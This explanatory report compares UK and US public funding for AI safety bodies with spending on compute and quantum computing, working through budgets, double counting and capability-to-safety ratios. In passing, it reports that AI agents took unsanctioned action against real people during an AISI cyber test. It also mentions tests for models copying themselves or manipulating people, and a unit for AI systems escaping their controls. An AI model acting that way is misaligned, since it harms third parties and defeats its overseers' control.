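# Government Funding for AI Safety Bodies Compared with Spending on Compute and Quantum Computing

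## What are governments paying for when they fund AI safety, compute and quantum computing?

Since 2023 the UK, the US, Japan and several other countries have set up AI safety bodies, which are state-funded taskforces, institutes or centres that test advanced AI models or research their risks. The same governments also fund supercomputers, AI chips and quantum computing, which is still largely experimental. Arguments about AI policy often compare the safety budgets with the compute and quantum budgets. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because the sums tend to cover different numbers of years, and some have only been promised while others have already been spent.

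Safety spending is public money for AI safety bodies and for outside research into the risks of AI. Capability spending is public money meant to make a country better at building or using AI and related technology. It includes public compute and quantum programmes.

### What an AI safety body does

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test leading AI models before and after release. In one kind of cyber test, they have a model attack a simulated computer network and see how far it gets. Other tests check whether a user can get round a model's safeguards, whether the model behaves as its developers intended, and whether it could copy itself or manipulate people. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's (2026) annual report for 2025–26. It also briefs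 ministers and officials, researches ways to make models safer, and gives away software such as Inspect, a toolkit other groups can use to run their own tests.

Not every safety body does all of this. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* listed research, standard-setting and international coordination as roles of the British and American bodies, but only research for those of Japan, Singapore and France. Standards here are agreed methods for testing a model or managing its risks. Unlike the others, the EU's AI Office also enforces a law, the EU AI Act, so part of its budget pays for regulation.

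The money goes on specialist staff, computing time and grants. Staff are costly because AI companies also want to hire people who can test frontier models. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring may also be limited by law. A 2026 bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the proposal, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

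Computing time matters more than it did when a quick test meant putting a few hundred questions to a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests agents, which work through a task in many steps, and each step adds to the computing bill. If testers stop an agent early to save money, they may record a failure where a patient attacker would have succeeded. AISI research published in 2026 found that raising the limit on computing changed both the measured ability of the agents and the apparent speed of progress. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes a briefing in which the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure systems. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber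 test, and it has since changed the security of its testing.

Grants pay researchers outside government. AISI's Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, with awards of up to £1 million, according to a UK government press release. The project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. Partner organisations supplied some of that money, so British public funding for the project was less than £27 million.

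### Public compute

Compute means the chips used for large calculations, the software that runs them, and the servers, cables and cooling around them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) loosely defines public compute as government-funded schemes that give particular groups access to these resources. A government can build general-purpose supercomputers for science, as the US Department of Energy does, or machines designed for AI, such as those of the UK's AI Research Resource. It can also support a network of smaller data centres. Instead of owning machines, it can give out vouchers for commercial cloud services, as India does as part of its IndiaAI programme.

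Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for video games. Training a model mostly means multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers, and a GPU does many of these calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks.

In a rough example with assumed prices, a government buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 million. Each chip draws one kilowatt, so together they need 10 megawatts before any cooling, which costs nearly $9 million a year at $100 per megawatt-hour if they run continuously. The building also needs cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a grid connection that can carry the load. Newer chips will outperform these within a few years, so a government that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy again.

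The official cost of a computing project may include more than the machine. DSIT (2026), in the memorandum explaining its 2026–27 budget to Parliament, puts the whole-life cost of the Met Office's supercomputing programme at £1.24 billion between 2018 and 2032, or about £85 million a year. That covers the machine, storage, hosting, network security, support and eventual decommissioning. The Met Office is the UK's weather service, so it is debatable whether its supercomputer belongs in a comparison with AI safety, and anyone who includes it should say so.

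### Quantum computers and quantum programmes

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Qubits can also become entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe the group. Describing 50 entangled qubits can take 2^50 numbers, about a quadrillion. But measuring them returns a single ordinary result, so the machine can't simply try every answer and read off the best one. A quantum algorithm helps only if it makes wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for a limited set of problems, including simulating molecules and factoring the large numbers on which much of today's encryption depends. GPUs do huge amounts of ordinary arithmetic on ordinary bits, and training today's AI models means passing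 trillions of words through that arithmetic. Quantum computers suit this job badly, because loading so much data into qubits is slow and the qubits are few and prone to error, so a government that funds one is not buying a faster way to train chatbots.

Government quantum funding usually pays for sensing and communication as well as computing, so a total labelled "quantum" overstates the money for computing, sometimes by a lot. Governments tend to fund the whole field together because the physics and much of the equipment overlap. Heat and stray magnetic fields easily disturb a quantum state, which causes errors in a computer but lets a sensor measure them. Quantum communication uses the same fragility to detect eavesdroppers, because intercepting an encryption key sent as quantum states disturbs those states. The proposed US National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act would create up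 to three NIST centres for quantum sensing, measurement and engineering, and would authorise NASA research on quantum satellite communications, according to an April summary by Senator Young's office (2026).

### From announcement to outturn

An announcement is a sum that a government says it will spend, often over several years. In the US, it may be followed by an authorisation, a law that permits a level of funding. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, explains that an authorisation provides no money by itself and that Congress need not fund everything it has authorised. The money comes from an appropriation, a law that allows an agency to make commitments that the Treasury must then pay. The agency usually has one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September) to make these commitments. Outlays are the payments themselves,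 which can come later. Outturn is the amount spent, as shown in the accounts after the year has ended.

These figures can differ widely, as CAISI's budget shows. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, according to the committee's record. A journalist could accurately report $10 million, $20 million or $120 million for the same office, but CAISI could use only the $10 million.

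The fiscal 2027 appropriation was still unsettled in late 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft bill dated 12 November. Agencies depended on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that typically funds agencies at the previous year's rate, and most bar new programmes. Delay can therefore hold back a young institution even if nobody votes to cut its budget.

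In Britain, a Spending Review sets each department's budget for several years, Parliament votes on the money for each year, and the annual accounts record what was actually spent. The 2025 review gave AISI £240 million. DSIT places this within a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, so AISI's funding averages £60 million a year, which matches the figure in the DSIT memorandum for 2026–27. DSIT includes that figure for context and says it is not a firm commitment, since Parliament votes on far larger totals. AISI's website gives £66 million per financial year, probably from an earlier budget.

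AISI's actual spending is harder to trace, because the chart of 2025–26 spending in DSIT's annual report has no separate entry for it. That spending may also differ from the plan. The department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office (2025), the UK's public spending watchdog.

### Capital, running costs and money counted twice

Capital spending buys assets that last beyond the year, such as a data centre. Running costs, which British budgets call resource spending, cover salaries, electricity and the like. In this everyday sense, nearly all of a safety body's spending is on running costs, and it needs a similar sum every year to keep testing. Most of the spending on a supercomputer comes early, so the gap between the two looks unusually wide in the year of purchase and unusually narrow two years later.

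Official budget labels do not reliably separate spending on equipment from spending on staff. DSIT counts research and development as capital, and it lists AISI's £60 million as research and development, so a safety researcher's salary can appear under the same heading as a supercomputer. Capital also includes financial investments. DSIT's 2026–27 plans contain £49.8 million of financial transactions for Sovereign AI, a programme that buys stakes in AI start-ups. The government may get this money back if the companies do well, unlike money it spends on research grants.

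Funding announcements can also count the same money twice. A minister can announce a five-year programme and then, a year later, announce its first large project, producing two headline sums for one stream of spending. The same error occurs when a total is added to one of its parts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the UK's £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan included AISI's £240 million, so adding the two to get £2.24 billion counts the £240 million twice. Even if everything else in the plan is treated as capability spending, the correct comparison is £1.76 billion to £240 million, or about 7.3 to 1. Using the full £2 billion would give 8.3 to 1. Money that is new to a safety body may also come from existing budgets, as the Centre for Future Generations noted of the EU AI Office's initial €46.5 million.

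### The safety ratio

The safety ratio is capability spending divided by safety spending, over the same years and in the same currency. Both figures should also come from the same stage of the budget, so that promised funding is not compared with actual spending.

Suppose a country announces 40 million for a safety institute over four years and 900 million for compute and quantum computing over three. The ratio of the totals is 22.5 to 1. But the institute gets 10 million a year while compute and quantum computing get 300 million, so the yearly ratio is 30 to 1. The totals understate the gap because the safety money is spread over more years. Yearly averages assume even spending, which is rarely the case for a supercomputer, so published yearly figures are better where they exist. If the compute programme then runs late and the country spends only 200 million a year on compute and quantum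 computing, the ratio falls to 20 to 1 even though the safety institute's funding hasn't changed.

AISI's budget is £240 million over four years. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research, plans to spend the same amount on large-scale compute in 2026–27 alone, according to the DSIT memorandum. That is four times AISI's funding for that year. The comparison doesn't cover all UK spending, because the government also funds compute and quantum technology through other budget lines.

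The harder problem is deciding whether a sum counts as safety or capability spending. Davies and Vipra list AI safety research among the uses that AI-focused public compute serves well, and the AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Some of the work on those machines is safety work, but their cost normally counts as capability spending. Small reclassifications matter because the safety budget is small. If safety researchers in the invented country used public compute worth 5 million a year, counting that sum as safety spending would leave 295 million for capability and 15 million for safety, and the ratio would drop from 30 to 1 to just under 20 to 1.

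## How has the United Kingdom divided its money since 2023?

In spring 2023 the British government promised about £900 million for supercomputing, £2.5 billion for quantum technology and £100 million for the taskforce that later became AISI. At face value that is £34 of capability spending for every £1 of safety spending, but the true gap was considerably smaller, mainly because the quantum money covered ten years. Since then Britain has changed government, shelved and then revived a supercomputer, and announced several more packages that partly overlap. Nearly all the sums are announced or planned amounts, not actual spending.

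### The promises of 2023

The government announced its compute and quantum money first, in the Budget of 15 March 2023. According to DSIT's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, it promised around £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and a new AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of AI computing for researchers and start-ups. It gave no end date for the money. Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, made the promise "subject to the usual business case processes", according to New Electronics' *Budget 2023* (2023), so officials still had to show that the machine was worth buying.

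The £2.5 billion for quantum covered 2024 to 2034, or about £250 million a year. DSIT described this as an increase of around £150 million a year, which implies that roughly £100 million a year would have continued anyway. Over the ten years, the increase accounts for about £1.5 billion of the £2.5 billion.

Hunt linked the two commitments in the Budget speech. Neowin's *UK to invest £900 million on exascale supercomputer* quotes Hunt as saying that AI needed "computing horsepower" and that the power its algorithms required "can also be provided by quantum computing". This description of the technology was misleading, since quantum computers are badly suited to training today's AI models. One can reasonably object that quantum research has little to do with AI and doesn't belong in the comparison. But Hunt, who announced the programme as Chancellor, presented it as computing power for AI,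 so there is a case for showing the ratio both with quantum and without.

The taskforce money followed on 24 April 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described it as start-up funding, "on top of" the £900 million for compute. Safety was only part of the stated purpose. Ministers also wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to spread their use across the economy. The money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but at the time one could fairly have counted some of the £100 million as capability spending.

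Over the following months the taskforce turned to testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. This was a long commitment for such a new body, but a general election had to be held within little more than a year.

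### The compute that Labour shelved

The government also expanded its compute plans in the November 2023 Autumn Statement, adding £500 million for the AIRR over two years.

Labour won the election in July 2024, and in August it shelved £1.3 billion of compute projects planned by the Conservatives. The cuts included £800 million for the exascale machine, which the University of Edinburgh was to host, and the extra £500 million for the AIRR. The new ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without budgeting for them. The £1.3 billion is larger than the £900 million in the March 2023 Budget because it covers announcements from both March and November of that year.

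The safety institute and the first phase of the AIRR both kept their funding. The AIRR's first phase consists of two AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025.

In June 2025, ten months after the cut, the government committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at the same university in Edinburgh, according to DSIT's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. It will replace the ageing ARCHER2. A list of every British compute promise since 2023 therefore includes two Edinburgh supercomputers, of which at most one will be built. In July 2025 DSIT planned to have the new machine running in 2027. That date looked doubtful by June 2026, when Reeves said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the government would "soon" invite bids to build it.

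### The 2025 Spending Review

The Edinburgh money was part of the Spending Review of 11 June 2025, the basis for most current British figures. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, allocated £2 billion for AI for the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30 (April 2026 to March 2030), according to extracts in the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The extracts list the Edinburgh supercomputer separately, under research and development.

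The £2 billion includes AISI's £240 million and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies. Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review* listed the unit among the main commitments. Another £48 million funds a scheme for PhD students, according to Civil Service World. The largest item is an expansion of the AIRR to at least twenty times its size. The Spending Review extracts give no cost for the expansion, but DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published a month later, put it at over £1 billion. These four items total about £1.8 billion, which leaves around £200 million for everything else, including university courses, fellowships and a fund to encourage firms to adopt AI. This remainder is only a rough guide, because the Sovereign AI Unit figure is a maximum and the AIRR figure is rounded.

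In October 2025 DSIT confirmed AISI's share of its research funding in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. AISI gets 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years. DSIT also allocated more than twice as much, over £550 million, to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's standards for quantities such as mass and time.

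In the Compute Roadmap, DSIT committed up to £2 billion to public compute "between now and 2030", made up of £1 billion or more for the AIRR, up to £750 million for Edinburgh, and at most £250 million for the rest. The Spending Review's £2 billion is a different total, which includes the AIRR money but not the Edinburgh money.

The roadmap also shows that DSIT expected investment in the AIRR to grow through the period and pass £300 million in 2029, as capacity rose from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a measure of how many AI calculations a machine can do each second. An even yearly average therefore overstates AIRR spending at the start and understates it at the end. DSIT guaranteed AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit a dedicated share of this capacity but did not publish its size. Based on what the government is paying for the expansion, each 1% of the AIRR that AISI uses is worth about £10 million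 over the period.

### Quantum computers and AI chips in 2026

On 17 March 2026 Reeves announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum, which the UK government described as a record in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'*. The two main parts were £2 billion for quantum and a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund.

In March, the government gave the £500 million fund a launch date, but the money was not new. The Spending Review had promised up to that amount for the Sovereign AI Unit nine months earlier, and DSIT set up the unit with the money in November 2025.

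The quantum money is harder to judge. The announcement gave no years, but a minister told the Commons on the same day that it was worth "up to £2 billion" and would run "over the next decade", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026). That is about £200 million a year, less than the £250 million a year promised in 2023. The government did not explain how the two pledges fit together. If the 2023 programme had spent evenly from 2024, about £2 billion would have remained for its last eight years, which matches the new figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to add the two pledges together and report £4.5 billion for quantum.

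Up to £1 billion of the £2 billion is for buying large quantum computers. The government plans to pay for prototypes, assess them, and bring the most promising into use. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* puts the purchases in the early 2030s, so much of this spending may fall after the current Spending Review ends. The amount spent will depend on whether companies can build machines worth buying. The March announcement also included £125 million for quantum networking and £205 million for sensing. These sums seem to be part of the £2 billion, which would leave at most £1.67 billion for computing.

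In June came the AI Hardware Plan, which aims to help British firms design and sell AI chips. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) put its value at over £1.1 billion of "public and private investment". The items with a price attached add up to £1.118 billion:

- £750 million for a new AIRR supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank, which the state owns, for a venture capital fund
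- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
- £80 million for skills, most of it for student bursaries and other training in chip design
- £18 million for research on hardware security

The supercomputer accounts for £750 million, two-thirds of the plan. That includes £400 million for specialised chips, of which £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that meet a set standard once they are made. The government had already announced £100 million of that commitment. None of the five items is obviously private money, so "private" probably refers to investors whom the venture fund is meant to attract.

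It is unclear how much of the £750 million is new. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* described it as "new" money for a machine due in 2030. But a year earlier the government had promised over £1 billion for the AIRR by 2030, and one would expect that money to pay for a large AIRR supercomputer. It is therefore safer to assume that the £750 million comes out of the £1 billion. Reeves's June speech called this machine and the Edinburgh one "complementary", so the money is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh.

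### The October 2026 package

By the autumn Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new Chancellor, John Healey. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Treasury published a set of AI measures. In the week before, flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had knocked government sites across Europe offline, Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*. Much of the money in the package is for defence against such problems.

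HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million" for AISI. The government published no total for the package. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at around £600 million, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put it at £621 million, the sum of the individual items.

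| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| **Security programmes** | **415** |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 |
| Sovereign AI research and procurement scheme | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships with regional mayors | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 |
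| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI that helps solve public policy problems | 15 |
| **Everything else** | **206** |
| **Total** | **621** |

Some of this money may also have been announced before. In August the Treasury launched a contest for AI start-ups, described in its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The contest appears to belong to the same procurement scheme that received £60 million in October, and it is unclear whether the £60 million is part of the £100 million or additional to it.

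The biosecurity programme also has up to £200 million in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic, half from each. This is mostly credit for using their models, along with access and technical support. The British total should exclude it because it is not public money and because credits usually cost a company less than their face value to provide. Even so, the face value of this support is up to twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the new biosecurity laboratory.

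The biggest gap in the figures is the period that each sum covers. Only the AI Economics Institute's £23 million has a stated period, which is three years. If AISI's £120 million were spread evenly over three financial years, starting with the next one in April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. If the government spent it over two years, AISI's budget would double to £120 million a year and then fall back. Over ten years, the period that the government chose for quantum, the increase would be only £12 million a year.

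Healey's Budget on 28 October confirmed the AISI and biosecurity money and added two items. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils. These raise the itemised total from £621 million to £685 million, while Koopman gave the whole package as "more than £700 million". The £10 million a year that the Treasury promised for studying AI's effect on jobs may explain the difference. The itemised total excludes it because it has no end date, but two years of it would bring the total to £705 million.

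The government also has an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the Foundation Model Taskforce of 2023. In September the Cabinet Office named Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, as its security adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions no budget for the taskforce, and none of the October items funds it. Unless the government publishes a separate allocation, the taskforce adds nothing to either side of the ratio.

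The press disagreed from the start about how much of the October package is safety spending. Reuters described it in a headline as AI security funding, while Koopman's headline in City AM described it as a £700 million bet by Healey "to boost British tech firms".

Safety gets £415 million of the £621 million (67%) on the broad reading, which counts all four security programmes, and £120 million (19%) on the narrow reading, which counts only AISI. One argument for the broad reading is that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to produce, so defences against them reduce the harm AI can do. Another is that testing a model is of limited use if nobody can act on a bad result.

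Most of the other £295 million pays for using AI or for general protection, and little of it pays for studying AI's risks. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks and includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security firms. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, which would be just as valuable in a natural pandemic. Similarly, fixing a hospital's software also protects it from human hackers. If safety spending means testing advanced models and researching their risks, the narrow reading is better, and only that reading can be compared with AISI's earlier budgets. The £40 million agentic unit is harder to classify, because its job is to deal with AI systems that escape control, but it sounds more like an emergency service than a research body.

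The package's ratio of capability to safety spending depends on what counts as safety. The AI Economics Institute studies jobs and productivity, so it belongs on neither side. That leaves £183 million of the original package that is clearly capability spending, or 44 pence for every £1 of the £415 million in safety spending. If only AISI's £120 million counts as safety, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. It rises to 4 to 1 if the cyber and biosecurity money is also counted as capability spending, on the grounds that it mostly pays for building and using AI.

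### Adding up without counting twice

| Announced | Purpose | Sum | Years covered | Overlap or later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Exascale supercomputer and AIRR | about £900m | not stated | £800m exascale machine shelved in August 2024 |
| March 2023 | Quantum | £2.5bn | 2024 to 2034 | may overlap with the 2026 quantum pledge |
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100m | not stated ("initial") | became AISI |
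| November 2023 | AIRR expansion | £500m | two years | shelved in August 2024 |
| June 2025 | AI | £2bn | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | includes AISI (£240m), Sovereign AI (up to £500m) and the AIRR |
| June 2025 | Edinburgh supercomputer | up to £750m | not stated | separate from the £2bn for AI |
| July 2025 | Compute Roadmap | up to £2bn | 2025 to 2030 | includes the AIRR (over £1bn) and Edinburgh |
| March 2026 | Quantum | up to £2bn | ten years | up to £1bn to buy machines, in the early 2030s |
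| March 2026 | Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | not stated | same money as in June 2025 |
| June 2026 | AI Hardware Plan | over £1.1bn | not stated | £750m supercomputer probably inside the AIRR money |
| October 2026 | AI package | £621m itemised | mostly not stated | AISI's £120m is additional |

The 2025 entries overlap, so adding them together overstates the funding. The government announced £2 billion for AI, £2 billion for compute, £1 billion for the AIRR, £750 million for Edinburgh, £500 million for Sovereign AI and £240 million for AISI, which add up to about £6.5 billion. Without double counting, the total is at most about £3 billion: £2 billion for AI, £750 million for Edinburgh and up to £250 million for other compute in the roadmap.

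UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over the four years from 2026, its largest single area of investment, according to a press release on the site UKPOL. That total includes work UKRI carries out on behalf of central government, so some of it is probably AIRR money that has already been counted. Some of the rest pays for ordinary academic research, part of which may concern safety. Without a breakdown, the total can't be included in the ratio.

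### The safety ratio in 2023 and now

The headline figures for 2023 were £3.4 billion for compute and quantum and £100 million for the taskforce, a ratio of 34 to 1. Excluding the £800 million exascale machine, which was cut, the ratio falls to 26 to 1, but the safety body received no extra money as a result.

A yearly comparison gives a much smaller ratio. The quantum programme was worth £250 million a year. The government gave no period for the £900 million of compute, but five years is a reasonable guess for a large supercomputer, which makes it £180 million a year. If the taskforce's £100 million covered 2023–24 and 2024–25, it had £50 million a year. The ratio of compute and quantum funding to taskforce funding is then 8.6 to 1, or 11 to 1 if the government spent the compute money over three years. For compute alone, spread over five years, the ratio is 3.6 to 1.

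These figures treat the whole £100 million as safety spending. If half of it went to infrastructure and public-service pilots, as the April 2023 announcement suggested it might, safety spending was £25 million a year and the ratio was at least 17 to 1.

For the current period, this comparison covers the four years of the Spending Review, April 2026 to March 2030. The £2 billion AI allocation includes £1.76 billion for capability, which gives the 7.3 to 1 ratio of capability to safety spending already calculated. Including Edinburgh, at up to £750 million, raises the ratio to 10.5 to 1. Quantum funding of £200 million a year adds £800 million over the four years, bringing capability spending to £3.31 billion. Before October 2026, Britain therefore planned to spend nearly £14 on capability for every £1 on safety.

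The October funding lowered the ratio, but the size of the drop depends on the interpretation. All the figures below assume that the government spends this funding by March 2030.

| Treatment of the October package | Capability (£m) | Safety (£m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the package | 3,310 | 240 | 13.8 to 1 |
| Only AISI counts as safety; cyber and biosecurity count as neither | 3,493 | 360 | 9.7 to 1 |
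| Only AISI counts as safety; cyber and biosecurity count as capability | 3,788 | 360 | 10.5 to 1 |
| AISI, cyber and biosecurity all count as safety | 3,493 | 655 | 5.3 to 1 |

The second row is the best single estimate. It is close to the yearly ratio for 2023 because, although AISI's average budget of £90 million a year would be almost twice the taskforce's, capability spending has grown at about the same pace. Counting the agentic unit as safety would lower the ratio of 9.7 to 8.7, and leaving out quantum would lower it to 7.5.

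Most of the remaining uncertainties could raise the ratio. If the £750 million AIRR supercomputer and the rest of the Hardware Plan are all new money, it rises to 12.8 to 1. If the 2026 quantum pledge also comes on top of the 2023 one, it rises to 15.6 to 1. However, the £1 billion for quantum computers may be spent almost entirely after March 2030. Spreading only the other £1 billion evenly over the decade would lower the ratio from 9.7 to 8.6.

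Delays could affect the ratio as much as definitions. If delays to the Edinburgh project pushed its £750 million outside the period, the ratio would drop from 9.7 to 7.6 without any increase in AISI's funding.

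## How does the United States divide its money?

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. In the same year the Energy and Defense departments committed about $813 million to the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research. With quantum research and shared computing for academics included, capability spending comes to about $116 for every $1 that went to CAISI. The ratio falls to $21 for every $1 if all of NIST's AI work counts as safety. These figures are rougher than the British ones, because the US has no equivalent of the Spending Review and Congress funds each agency separately, one year at a time.

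### CAISI's budget so far

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The limit was again $10 million for fiscal 2026.

The 2026 money also came late. After a record-breaking government shutdown, Congress passed the spending bill in January, more than three months into the fiscal year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the bill, which directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole and "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI. Congress set no minimum for CAISI, so NIST could have given it less than $10 million and still followed the instructions.

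NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million, which is probably the original $10 million adjusted for inflation. NIST added $0.947 million to its AI budget for inflation and asked for another $16.053 million for CAISI. Adding both to the original $10 million gives exactly $27 million, the total NIST requested for CAISI in 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the total as $28 million, which seems to count the inflation adjustment twice.

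An appropriation also doesn't show exactly how much an agency spends. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed $38.2 million, according to its budget submission. The remaining $12.8 million was more than CAISI's allocation for the following year. NIST planned to commit $70 million in 2026, when its AI budget was $56 million, presumably using money carried over. It did not publish CAISI's share of either figure, so CAISI may have spent more or less than its $10 million allocation in 2026.

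Counting CAISI's entire budget as safety spending in the usual sense is generous. The centre tests models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, but it also does other work. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: helping AI spread through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

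### The request for 2027

The administration's budget for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, a task that NIST's submission links to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

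The money would create 34 posts, including AI evaluation scientists, research engineers and specialists in cyberattacks. Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase, partly because NIST expects the posts to be vacant for a quarter of the year on average. The rest would go mainly on contracts, equipment and services. The highest salary in NIST's plan is $169,279, a fraction of what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier AI systems in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five.

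CAISI did unusually well in the proposed budget. AI was the only NIST programme for which the administration proposed an increase, while the agency's total would fall by 54%, from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of that fall comes from removing $663.2 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had added to NIST's 2026 budget. Without those projects, the cut would be 28%. In 2026, Congress gave them 66 times as much of NIST's money as it allowed for CAISI.

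The same budget would cut around $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defence agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). If cyber defence counts as safety spending, as it does in the broad reading of Britain's October 2026 package, the administration proposed to cut US safety spending by far more than it would add through CAISI.

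### What Congress has done with the request

Presidents' budget requests do not reliably predict what Congress will provide. The administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for fiscal 2026, but Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

Gates and Szakal reported in June that the House bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested. The bill would give the whole agency $1.3 billion, including $274.6 million for members' projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and has no separate figure for CAISI.

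The House and Senate also propose different amounts for the bill that covers NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and the Commerce and Justice departments. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* allows $77.3 billion, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion. In 2026, CAISI's allocation appeared in the statement attached to the final compromise. If Congress does the same for 2027, CAISI won't know its budget until the House and Senate agree.

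In the meantime, the stopgap law limits CAISI to about $10 million a year, so NIST will probably have to wait to fill most of the 34 new posts.

### The argument over CAISI's authorisation

The executive branch created CAISI, so a president can rename or close it without asking Congress. Obernolte's bill would change that by writing CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, Roll Call reported.

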